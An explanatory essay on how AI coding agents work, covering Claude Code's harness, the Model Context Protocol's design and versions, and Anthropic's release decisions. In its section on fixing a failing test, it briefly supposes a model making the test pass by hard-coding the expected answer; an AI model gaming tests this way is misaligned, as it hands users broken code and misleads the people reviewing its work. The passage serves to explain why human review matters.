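# Claude Code, the Model Context Protocol and the Spread of AI Agents

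## What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by using tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a passage. Most people first used these models as chatbots, which reply and then wait for the next message. An agent can search files, run programs and query databases as it works, and it continues until it finishes the job, it reaches a preset limit or a person stops it.

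In November 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data sources. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, a programming agent that works in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Competitors have adopted the protocol and now sell their own coding agents.

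People in the field use the word "agent" loosely. Writing from an Anthropic developer conference, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained that every talk had used the word dozens of times without defining it, until Hannah Moran of Anthropic offered "models using tools in a loop". Her definition excludes much of what companies sell as agents. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points, whereas in an agent the model itself directs the steps.

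### Fixing one failing test

Programmers write tests, which are small automatic checks that run their code and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose an online shop has a test that checks whether a price of 50 with 10 per cent off comes to 45, and the test fails. The shop's programmer opens Claude Code in the folder that holds the code and asks it to fix the failing test. Anthropic's manual for the product, *How Claude Code works*, uses nearly the same request as its example and lists six steps, which might run as follows for the shop.

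1. The model requests a run of the tests.
2. It reads the error message: expected 45, got 49.9.
3. It searches the code for whatever computes discounts.
4. It reads the file that the search turned up, where one line subtracts 0.10 from the price instead of a tenth of the price.
5. It edits that line.
6. It requests another run of the tests, and this time they pass.

The model chose that order as it worked. If the search had found nothing, the model would have tried different search terms or looked through the folder. In a workflow for the same repair, ordinary software would pick the likely file and choose which tests to run, and the model would only write the replacement line.

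Step 6 also explains why agents caught on in programming. Anthropic points out that automatic tests let an agent check its own work and try again, which is much harder with, say, a legal brief. But code can pass a test and still be wrong. A model could make the shop's test pass by adding a line that returns 45 whenever the price is 50. For reasons like this, the guide still calls for people to review the code.

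An AI agent consists of a model, a harness and connections to outside tools. The model's output determines what the agent does next, but that output is only text, so the model cannot open a file or start a program.

The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. Claude Code is a harness. It passes the programmer's instruction to the model, carries out each request the model sends back, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. It also sets what the agent may do without asking.

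The harness can reach the files and commands on the programmer's own machine from the start, but it needs connections to reach other systems. For example, a customer's complaint about the discount might be on GitHub, the website where many teams keep their code, and the correct rates might be in a company database. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connector before MCP. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through the protocol. Once someone writes one for a system, any application that supports MCP can use it. On launch day, Anthropic published ready-made servers for systems including GitHub, the messaging service Slack and the Postgres database.

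Tool calling connects the model to everything else. The model outputs a structured request, and outside software carries it out and returns the result. In step 1, the request would contain the name of a tool, such as "run a command", and the command itself. The model can write this request because the harness has already sent it a description of each tool and the required request format.

Those descriptions can determine whether an agent works. Anthropic reports that when its engineers built an agent for a test of programming skill, they spent more time on the tools than on the overall instructions. After moving to a different folder, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which start from the current folder. The engineers fixed this in the harness, without changing the model, by making the tool require absolute paths, which start from the top of the disk. The model then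 used the tool without error.

### Ability, spread and timing

That repair makes it harder to describe what an agent can do. Capability means what a model can do on a task with suitable tools, time and instructions, but any measurement of it uses a particular harness. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) reports two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, of which 489 worked on Anthropic's machines. With a simple harness (tools for running commands, editing files and writing down plans) and one attempt per problem, the model solved 63.7% of the 489. Anthropic then let the same model make several attempts at each problem, threw out those that broke existing tests, and had a scoring model pick the best of the rest. This raised the result to 70.3%, or about 32 more problems.

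A single score describes a model and its harness together. One could call 70.3% the model's true capability, which the simpler set-up failed to bring out, or one could credit the extra machinery with adding something the model lacked. Part of the gain came from using more computing power on each problem, which is different from having a better harness in everyday use.

Deployment is how widely people use a model and how much freedom they give it. It can lag far behind capability. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Freedom counts as much as the number of users. A million people who let a model edit and run their code have deployed it more fully than a million who ask a chatbot for a corrected line and paste it in themselves.

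Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier something happened than it would have without a given release. Suppose Anthropic's competitors would have agreed on a similar standard by June 2025 if Anthropic had never published MCP. Then MCP brought a common standard forward by about seven months, regardless of how many people use it today. If they would instead have kept building incompatible connectors for years, MCP brought the standard forward by years. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so any estimate has to rest on what existed beforehand and what rivals were already developing.

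### From November 2024 to late 2026

In the summer of 2024, David Soria Parra of Anthropic proposed an open protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers, and the two spent the next few months building it, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. By then, the payments company Block and a firm named Apollo had built it into their systems, and Zed, Replit, Sourcegraph and other makers of programming tools were working on support.

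Anthropic released Claude Code as a "limited research preview" on 24 February 2025, the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It described Claude Code as its first agentic coding tool and reported that in early tests the tool had finished, in a single pass, tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic did not report how often it failed. The company said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding so that it could improve future models.

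On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software, announced a new fund to take over the protocol. The fund, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), started with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of Anthropic's main competitors. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted the protocol. The existing maintainers stayed in charge of the protocol's development. Claude Code was not part of the donation and remains Anthropic's own product.

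By late November 2026, developers had downloaded the protocol's software kits 5 billion times. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the latest 30 days, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads have grown steeply, but they don't measure the number of people or agents, because an automated system that reinstalls the kit for every test run adds to the total each time. The current version of the protocol dates from July 2026.

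Claude Code began in the terminal and now also runs in a desktop application, in code editors, in a web browser and from Slack. At its launch, Anthropic advertised it as "keeping you in the loop at every step". According to Anthropic, terminal sessions in current versions normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's riskier actions.

Commercial figures come from a weaker source, the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Its article *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) puts Claude Code's annualised revenue (current sales projected over a year) at about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and more than $14 billion in June. It also reports that OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, reached 20 million weekly users in August, while Claude Code's growth slowed. The Codex number may include people who use OpenAI's agent for general office work, since internal data that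 the broadcaster CNBC obtained gave about the same total for the coding and office products together.

### Why Anthropic, and two questions

Anthropic has set itself a particular standard for the effects of its protocol and its agent. Its founders started the company believing that AI might transform the world within a decade and that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems behave well. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that much of the necessary safety research is possible only on frontier models, the most advanced of their time, so some institution must build them while putting safety first. The statement also says "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", which makes agents an awkward subject for the company. Anthropic wrote this to explain why it generally does not publish capabilities research, which it defined as work to make AI systems better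 at any sort of task. Anthropic did not promise to hold back products.

In a passage more relevant to agents, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It also described the opposite danger, that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, and warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy AI systems nobody should trust. A reader who commented on a forum copy of the statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company meant to avoid these dangers by staying near the front of the field but not at the very front. The remark is second-hand and may never have been policy. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's actions in February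 2025, when it presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the best model on SWE-bench Verified and released Claude Code alongside it.

Two questions follow.

- Did the releases of MCP and Claude Code raise what agents can do, or how fast agents spread?
- Did building early make agents safer?

Anthropic's 2023 statement treats capability and deployment as separate worries, and the evidence for each is different. A benchmark score can show whether a harness gets more out of a model. Figures for downloads, users and revenue are evidence of deployment, but they don't show whether it happened sooner than it otherwise would have. A protocol that everyone would have had a few months later anyway accelerated very little. Capability and deployment may also speed each other up, because Anthropic released Claude Code partly to learn how to make better models. Whether the releases conflict with the statement also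 depends on what counts as "dangerous". Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the systems of the day posed no imminent concern, and it left open whether future AI would act independently or merely produce information for people. Someone who thinks the agents of 2026 are still fairly harmless can accept that the releases sped up their spread and see no conflict with the statement.

The second question is what Anthropic may have gained in exchange. According to the norm-setting argument, a safety-focused developer that builds agent infrastructure early can make safer practices standard across the industry. This requires that Anthropic's practices are safer in actual use, that other companies copy them, and that those companies would not soon have adopted something as good on their own. Agents could have both spread faster and become safer, in which case the remaining disagreement is over how to weigh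 one against the other.

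## How Claude Code works

A language model retains nothing between requests, so with each call Claude Code must send everything the model needs to choose its next step. Much of the harness exists to put that text together.

### What the harness sends

A request to the model contains the system prompt (Anthropic's standing instructions to the model), descriptions of the tools, the project's notes and the whole conversation so far, according to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who want to run the same loop inside their own software.

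The project's notes sit in CLAUDE.md, a plain text file that programmers keep beside their code. For the online shop with the failing discount test, the file might give the command that runs the tests and state that all prices include tax. The harness sends this file with every request. The model also writes its own notes as it works, such as a user's preferences, in a file named MEMORY.md. When a session begins, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first. The harness also inserts reminders, such as when a file has changed on disk since the model read it. Anthropic warns users that if Claude follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a credit line for itself to saved changes, the rule may come from one of these reminders.

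All of this has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. One large file can use thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each MCP server adds its own tool descriptions, which could fill the window quickly, so by default the harness now sends only the tools' names and supplies a full description when the model looks one up.

### A few general tools and a shell

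The model gets a fairly short list of tools. It can read, edit and create files, find files by name or by their contents, search the web and fetch pages. It can also run commands in the shell, the program that carries out what a programmer types in the terminal.

The shell matters most because it lets the model run tests, install software or use a company's own scripts without Anthropic having to build a tool for each. AI Engineer's *Claude Code & the evolution of agentic coding* (2025), the write-up of a conference talk by Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, describes his method for adding a new program. The user asks Claude to run the program's help command and then record the useful parts in CLAUDE.md. A traditional code editor would often need a plugin to do the same.

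### One bug fix, turn by turn

To repair the shop's failing test, the harness first sends the model the programmer's request, along with the instructions, notes and tool descriptions. A turn is one round trip, in which the model outputs something and the harness acts on it.

| Turn | What the model outputs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the tests in the shell | Runs them and adds the output to the conversation: expected 45, got 49.9 |
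| 2 | A request to search the code for "discount" | Returns the matching lines and the names of their files |
| 3 | A request to read the file that computes prices | Returns the text of the file |
| 4 | Two requests: replace the faulty line, then run the tests again | Saves a copy of the file, makes the replacement, runs the tests and returns the result: all passed |
| 5 | A sentence saying that the discount now works, with no tool request | Shows the sentence to the programmer and stops |

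The harness runs the two requests in turn 4 in order because the test depends on the edit. It can run several searches or file reads at the same time because they don't change anything. If the user or a rule blocks a request, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue.

The loop ends when the model produces a reply without a tool request. Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the job is done. If the model had skipped the second test run and written that the discount now worked, the harness would still have stopped. The developer version has no limit on turns or spending unless someone sets one. A limit of three turns would have stopped the shop's agent just before its edit.

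### Long sessions, subagents, plans and hooks

Every turn makes the conversation longer, and a long job eventually approaches the limit of the context window. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code, but Anthropic cautions that it may lose specific instructions from early in the session. An instruction such as "leave the refunds code alone" would survive if it were in CLAUDE.md, because the harness sends that file with each request.

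Subagents also save space in the main agent's context window. The main agent can give part of a job to a second agent that has its own context window. For example, it might ask a subagent to find every place in the shop's code that calculates a price. The subagent might read forty files, but only its final answer returns to the main agent, adding a paragraph or so to the main conversation. The main agent has to rely on that answer because it doesn't see the files.

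In plan mode, the model explores the code and proposes a plan, but it doesn't change the source files until the user agrees. In The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast interview *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny says he starts almost every session this way. He goes back and forth with the model until the plan is right, and he says recent models then nearly always carry it out correctly on the first attempt.

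Hooks are the strictest part of the harness. A hook is the user's own code that runs at a fixed point in the loop, such as before each tool request or when the agent finishes. The model will probably follow a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids deleting customer records, but a hook that recognises and rejects such a command prevents it from running. A hook can also run the tests when the model stops, instead of relying on the model to run them.

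### Why the harness is thin

In the loop, the model chooses the files, orders the steps and decides when to stop. *How Claude Code is built* (Gergely Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with the founding team, describes the product as a lightweight shell on top of the model. The team tries to write as little decision-making code as possible, and the most complicated part of the product was the system that asks users to approve actions.

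Cherny and the product manager Cat Wu explained their approach in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from the product's first months. For compaction, the team tried rewriting old tool requests and cutting old messages, then settled on asking Claude to summarise the conversation. For memory, they considered elaborate designs but shipped a text file that the harness reads automatically. Cherny said they had deliberately built something bare that might become a big product as the models improved, instead of a polished code editor that would have had more appeal at the time.

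Cherny gave two reasons for that bet in his conference talk. The team did not yet know what the best interface for a coding model was, so it imposed as little as it could. He was also influenced by *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods that benefit from more computing power tend to win out in AI. Sutton was writing about research methods. Cherny extended the argument to product design, reasoning that code written to make up for a model's weakness becomes a burden once the next model no longer has that weakness. Wu told Latent Space that her team plans around what models will be able to do well three months from now.

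The best evidence for this reasoning is that in the summer of 2026 the team shortened the system prompt for its newest models by 80%. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) gives the details. The newer models did better without the many examples that earlier models had needed. Flat prohibitions caused trouble when they conflicted with a user's later instructions. The old prompt also told the model always to verify changes to a web page, which made little sense for small text edits. Older models still receive the full prompt, so how well a thin harness works depends on the model's judgement.

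A "thin" program can still contain a lot of code. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release, which Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The approval system, the terminal display and dozens of optional features all require code, even if little of it tells the model how to fix a bug.

The approach was also expensive for users. In the product's first months, Claude Code cost about $6 a day per active user, or about $120 over twenty working days, while Cursor, a popular AI code editor, cost $20 a month. Wu said the aim was to get the smartest behaviour out of the model, and that cost mattered mainly because it goes along with slowness.

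### From a music question to a product

Anthropic worked on coding models long before it had a coding product. 字母榜's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a history that Anthropic compiled from staff accounts, starts with the research of 2021. The company's first product effort, in 2022, was a coding assistant inside a code editor. It could chat and offer several suggestions, but it could not search through files or run tests. Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers connected a model in their research to a command line that stayed open inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer, so that the model could run its code and see the results.

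Cherny joined in September 2024 and soon came across an internal research tool named Clide. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that a colleague rejected his first code contribution because he had written it by hand, and said to use Clide instead. Clide was not an agent, it took about 40 seconds to start, and Cherny needed half a day to learn its settings. It then produced a working contribution in one attempt. This astonished Cherny, who knew AI mainly as a way to complete single lines of code.

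Cherny's own prototype began as a way to learn Anthropic's public API. He built a chatbot in the terminal so he wouldn't have to design a graphical interface, and he spent only a couple of days on it, according to Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. Then he gave it one tool, the shell, and asked what music he was listening to. The model wrote a short script in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications, that got the answer from his music player. Cherny didn't know AppleScript and would not have thought of writing code for that. The ability to edit files came next.

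He has since called the opportunity a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do things that no product let it do. Other coding agents existed at the time, including Aider, which also ran in the terminal, so he overstates when he recalls that every coding product was a code editor or an add-on to one. His story still bears on counterfactual acceleration. If one engineer could build a useful first version in days on an interface open to any customer, others could have done the same, and the model or the idea was probably what was scarce.

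Orosz dates the first version of Claude Code for general internal use to November 2024 and reports that about 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and half by the fifth. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was puzzled and asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use it.

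Orosz reports that Anthropic debated whether to release Claude Code or keep it for internal use. When he asked Cherny on the podcast whether the productivity gain had been the reason to hold it back, Cherny agreed. Cherny said the company released it to "study safety in the wild". He argued that laboratory tests show only part of how a model behaves, and that watching real users reveals risks the tests miss. He believes this has made the models much safer.

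Amodei remembers it differently. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that around the start of 2025 he had urged staff to try using the company's models to speed up their research. When he saw how quickly they adopted the tool, which he thinks was then named Claude CLI, he concluded: "Probably we should launch this externally, right?" His reasoning was commercial. Hundreds of Anthropic's programmers liked the tool, so outside programmers probably would too. He did not mention safety in explaining the decision. In the earlier Latent Space interview, Cherny also cited strong internal use, along with a wish to learn how people use agents, and did not present safety as the deciding reason.

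The accounts are compatible, since a company can release a product for several reasons. But they all come from people at Anthropic looking back on a success, and none includes the names of those who wanted to keep the tool private or a detailed version of their case. The safety motive is therefore plausible but thinly documented. Amodei's figures suggest that Anthropic did not give up much by releasing the tool. He estimated that coding models sped up the company's overall work by 15–20% in early 2026 and by perhaps 5% six months earlier, which he considered too little to matter. Those estimates imply that the advantage at stake in February 2025 was even smaller, though a secret tool might have become more valuable as the models improved.

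### Longer runs and other places to work

Wu remembers reading every permission prompt carefully when Claude Code came out, and often saying no. By mid-2026 she could have the newest model build many features from start to finish. Cherny stopped editing code by hand in November 2025, when he began using Claude Opus 4.5. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that Cherny had not edited code by hand for eight months.

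The basic loop is the same, but people now run it inside other loops. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* (2026) describes the ordinary case, in which a user's prompt starts the work and the model decides when it has finished. It also covers loops that run towards a goal, on a schedule or on the agent's own initiative, without a prompt for each round.

Programmers also run several agents at once. Early in 2026 Cherny kept five terminal tabs open, each with its own copy of the code so the agents would not overwrite each other's work. He started a task in one tab, usually in plan mode, and moved to the next while the first agent worked. He also began launching agents from his phone in the morning, and guessed that he wrote between a third and half of his code that way.

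Some of the work now happens outside the terminal. Many users leave a laptop plugged in overnight with several sessions open and direct them by phone, a habit Wu told Willison she had not expected. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in the summer of 2026, puts the agent in a team's Slack channel, where several people can steer the same job. A team can tell it once to watch for bug reports, and it will propose a fix for each new one. In July Wu said that Anthropic's internal version accounted for 65% of the code changes the company's product engineering team accepted.

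This amount of output has changed who reviews the code. A named engineer still has to approve each change to the core of Claude Code. For the outer layers, Anthropic increasingly lets an automated reviewer, which runs on Claude, do the whole review. Wu said the company took more than six months to reach that point, starting with human review of everything and dropping it only for files where the automated reviewer had caught every problem.

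Anthropic extended the approach to people who don't program in January 2026, when it launched Cowork, an agent that handles files, spreadsheets and web pages. Cherny told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, that his team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. He has called coding "solved", but he told Platformer that he means the kind he does, on fairly new and simple code. The model was still making mistakes in the large, complicated systems of some of Anthropic's biggest customers.

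## How the Model Context Protocol works

Claude Code can reach many outside systems through the shell, because their vendors often provide command-line programs. A chat application usually has no shell, so before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) it needed a custom connector for each system.

If N applications each use M tools, they need N × M separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs one adapter, for a total of N + M. Ten applications and 1,000 tools would need 10,000 connectors without the protocol but only 1,010 adapters with it. Adding an eleventh application would take another 1,000 connectors or one more adapter.

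### Where the sum flatters the protocol

The sum is based on every application needing every tool. If each of the ten applications instead needed 50 tools that none of the others used, developers would have to write 500 separate connectors without the protocol and 510 adapters with it. The protocol saves work only when several applications share tools.

The sum also treats every connector as equally hard to write. Tom Bedor, in *MCP is a Fad*, points out that the formats for describing tools to different models have the same meaning and differ only slightly in layout. Free software libraries such as LangChain already translate between them, so a developer can write a tool once and use it with any model. This helps people who build their own agent, but not someone who wants to add a tool to ChatGPT or Claude's desktop application, whose code they can't change. A common protocol is most useful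 in the second case.

Many MCP servers are also built on an interface that already existed. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 official servers from companies with a public web API, which lets other programs use their service. It found that 88.6% of the servers relied on that API for some or all of their tools, and that 92% did little more than pass requests along to it. The share of all MCP servers that rely on an existing API is probably lower, because the study left out companies without a public one.

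These servers also cover only part of each service. In the 42 cases where a server could be compared with a full description of the API, the typical server offered 19% of the available operations. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, and its MCP server has 51 tools. The 1,010 adapters would therefore offer fewer functions than 10,000 complete connectors. A short list does have an advantage, because models choose less accurately as the number of tools grows.

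Mastouri and colleagues also wrote software that generates MCP servers from API descriptions. At first 76% of the tools they sampled worked, and automatic repairs to the descriptions raised this to 94.2%. If software can write most of an adapter, the protocol saves little engineering work on each one, and its main contribution is that everyone writes adapters to the same standard.

### Host, client and server

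The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview for developers calls the AI application, such as Claude Code, the host. The client is the part of the host that communicates with one MCP server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. People often use "client" for the whole application, as Anthropic did when it launched the protocol.

A server can offer three things:

- Tools are functions that the model can ask to run, such as a search of a database.
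- Resources are data that the application can read, such as a list of the database's tables.
- Prompts are reusable templates, such as a set of example questions with the right query for each.

Tools are far more common than resources or prompts. In December 2025 Bedor searched the public code on GitHub for the labels that mark each kind in one popular programming style, and found about 58,000 results for tools, 9,000 for resources and 6,000 for prompts. The count is rough, but it fits the protocol's main use, which is to let agents act.

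### One exchange

Suppose the online shop keeps its discount rates in a database and a colleague has written an MCP server for the database. The programmer connects Claude Code to that server and asks whether 10 per cent is the right discount for kettles.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. One tool, `get_discount`, takes the name of a product. The host adds these tools to its own, such as file search and the shell, and makes them all available to the model.

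The model then outputs a request for `get_discount` with "kettle" as the product. The host looks up which server offers that tool, and the client for that server sends it a message. In simplified form, the message is:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_discount",
    "arguments": { "product": "kettle" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the rate in the database and returns:

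```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "10 per cent" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The client uses the matching number 7 to identify which request this result belongs to. The host then adds the text to the conversation, as it does with any other tool result.

The model does not communicate directly with the server. It requests an MCP tool the same way it requests a built-in one, so any model that can call tools can use the protocol. The host application controls how each request is handled, including whether to ask the user before sending it to the server. The protocol covers only the exchange between client and server, so one product can tightly control a server that another barely restricts.

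### Local and remote connections

A local server runs on the user's own computer. The host starts it as a separate program and exchanges messages with it directly, usually as its only client. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and many clients reach it over the web. For example, Sentry, a company that tracks software errors, runs one for its customers on its own platform.

At launch, Anthropic's desktop application supported only local servers, and the company promised tools for remote servers later. The first version of the protocol included a way to connect over the web, but a standard method for deciding who could use a server came four months after launch. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for the second version, dated 26 March 2025, lists an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth is a family of standards that lets users give one application limited access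 to their account on another service without sharing their password.

The current process is in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). If the shop's server were remote, it would work as follows.

1. The client sends a request, and the server refuses it and tells the client which login service to use.
2. The client opens that login page in the user's browser.
3. The user agrees to a particular kind of access, such as reading prices.
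4. The login service gives the client a token, a string of characters that proves the user agreed.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

If the agent later tries to change a price, the server can refuse the request and specify the extra permission required. The client can then ask the user to grant it.

Each token is valid for a single server. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass them on, which limits the damage if one server is insecure or malicious. But authorisation is optional and applies only to connections over the web. Local servers are supposed to take passwords and keys from the settings of the computer they run on.

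Anthropic published a protocol for giving models access to private data before the protocol had a standard for controlling that access, which is relevant to the norm-setting argument. The gap was less serious because servers were mainly local at the time, and the maintainers closed it within months. Even so, anyone who wrote a remote server in the meantime had to work out access control without guidance from the standard.

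### Five versions in under two years

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | First version |
| 26 March 2025 | Authorisation; a new method for remote connections; labels for tools that only read data or may destroy it |
| 18 June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server; a way for servers to ask the user questions |
| 25 November 2025 | Requests for permission in stages, as the agent needs it |
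| 28 July 2026 | No stored sessions; extensions; stricter authorisation; a policy for retiring features |

The March 2025 version of the protocol introduced a way to pack several requests into one message, and the June version removed it, according to an unofficial version history by the software company Speakeasy.

The July 2026 version made the largest changes. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the original design suited one application connected to one server program on the same computer. The two began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and listed their features, and the server kept a record of the session. This became a burden for large remote services, which spread requests among many copies of a server. Only the copy that took part in the handshake had a record of the session, so operators had to route each client to the same copy every time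 or build a shared store of sessions.

The final version has no handshake and no sessions. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's features, so any copy of the server can handle it. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished order, can return a reference number, and the job then depends on the model copying that number correctly into its next request. The protocol's maintainers reported in their release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that this works better than hidden session records, because the model can see the number and pass it from one tool to another.

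The change also affects what happens when a connection breaks. Clients could previously resume an interrupted response, but the July version requires them to send a new request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. Repeating a discount lookup only takes extra time, but a tool that issues refunds needs its own check against paying twice, since the first request may already have gone through.

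Servers can still ask the user a question during a job. The server returns the question as its result, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company whose server keeps no sessions, said it could now ask users to confirm a query that would delete data.

Features that only some applications need can now become extensions, which are separate from the core protocol. The client and server each declare which extensions they support. The Tasks extension lets a server respond to a slow job with an identifier that the client uses to check on progress. The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply a small interactive page that appears inside the chat.

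The authorisation changes address a risk of connecting one client to many servers. Each server may use a different login service, and a client that confuses two of them could send a secret to the wrong one. When a login service's reply includes the service's identity, the client must now check it before going further. The client must also keep each service's credentials separate and never use them with another service. Login services are still only advised to include their identity, although the maintainers expect to make this compulsory.

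Under the new retirement policy, features that the maintainers deprecate must stay in the protocol for at least twelve months. Sampling, which let a server request text from the host's model, was one of the first. The old handshake had no notice period because the maintainers removed it in the same release that introduced the policy. If a server doesn't support the client's version, it can reject the request and list the versions it supports, and the client can try again with one they share. Older servers therefore work only with clients that still support the older versions.

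### The cost in working memory

MCP uses up the model's context window in two ways. If the host loads every tool's description at the start, the descriptions take up space even when the model never uses the tools. The results of tool calls also take up space.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives an example in which five servers with 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the conversation began. GitHub's 35 tools took about 26,000, or roughly 740 each, while Slack's 11 took about 21,000, or 1,900 each, so much of the token use depends on how a server's developer describes its tools. Anthropic had seen tool descriptions use 134,000 tokens in its own systems. Turland (2026), in *What is MCP Tool Search?*, reports that one developer had used 66,000 tokens, a third of the model's 200,000-token window, before typing anything.

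Tool results can use many tokens when an agent moves data between two systems. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive to Salesforce, a customer database. The model receives the whole transcript as the result of one tool call, then writes it all out again in its request to the other tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make mistakes in the copying.

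Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposed that the model write a short program instead. The program fetches the transcript and passes it straight to Salesforce, and the model sees only a brief confirmation. The model also reads the descriptions of only the two tools it needs. By Anthropic's figures, this cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000.

That figure comes from a single example that suits the method well. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points on one test and five on another. The method can also keep private data, such as customers' email addresses, out of the model's context. Unlike direct tool calls, however, it requires the host to run code that a model has just written, which calls for a secure environment, limits on computing power and monitoring.

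The more common remedy is tool search, in which the model looks up a tool's description only when it needs it. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. It also improved accuracy on Anthropic's MCP tests, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5, the newer model, suggests that better models handle a long list of tools more easily, though it also had less room to improve.

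Claude Code gained tool search in January 2026, and OpenAI's Codex made it the default on 25 June, according to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Search by Default* (2026). Each search adds a round trip to the model, so Anthropic says that loading all the tools is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten. The July version of the protocol tells clients how long they may reuse a list of tools and advises servers to keep the list in the same order. This lets an AI company reuse its earlier processing of the same text, but the descriptions that the host loads still take up space in the context window.

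Some programmers avoid having to load MCP descriptions by not using the protocol. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs more effective. A coding agent can run such programs from its shell. The shell can therefore partly replace MCP for agents like Claude Code, and MCP is probably more useful in applications that have no shell.

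### What the protocol leaves to the model

MCP gives a model access to tools but does not make it better at choosing or using them. The model still has to recognise that it needs a tool, pick the right one and fill in the inputs. It relies on descriptions written by the server's author, which the protocol includes but cannot ensure are accurate. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 servers, found repeated tool names in 73% of them. About a third gave wrong meanings for some inputs, and 29% did not describe what a tool returns.

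Agents also ignore useful tools. *CodeCompass* (2026) gave a coding agent an MCP tool that maps how parts of a program depend on each other. The agent did not call it in 51 of 88 trials. The average score was 99.5% with the tool and 80.2% without it. The agent chose when to use the tool, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Better-formatted instructions led the agent to use the tool more often on some tasks, with no change to the protocol.

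Using a tool can make results worse. In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 30 sets of MCP tools, mostly for searching the web and reference sites. They told the models to use the tools on standard tests, such as exam questions and short programming problems, and studied the cases where the models did so. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.5%, and the models read between 3.25 and 236.5 times as many tokens. Most of these problems already contained what the model needed to solve them, so the searches mainly added distracting text. The result is weak evidence about tasks that depend on outside information, and the models are now old.

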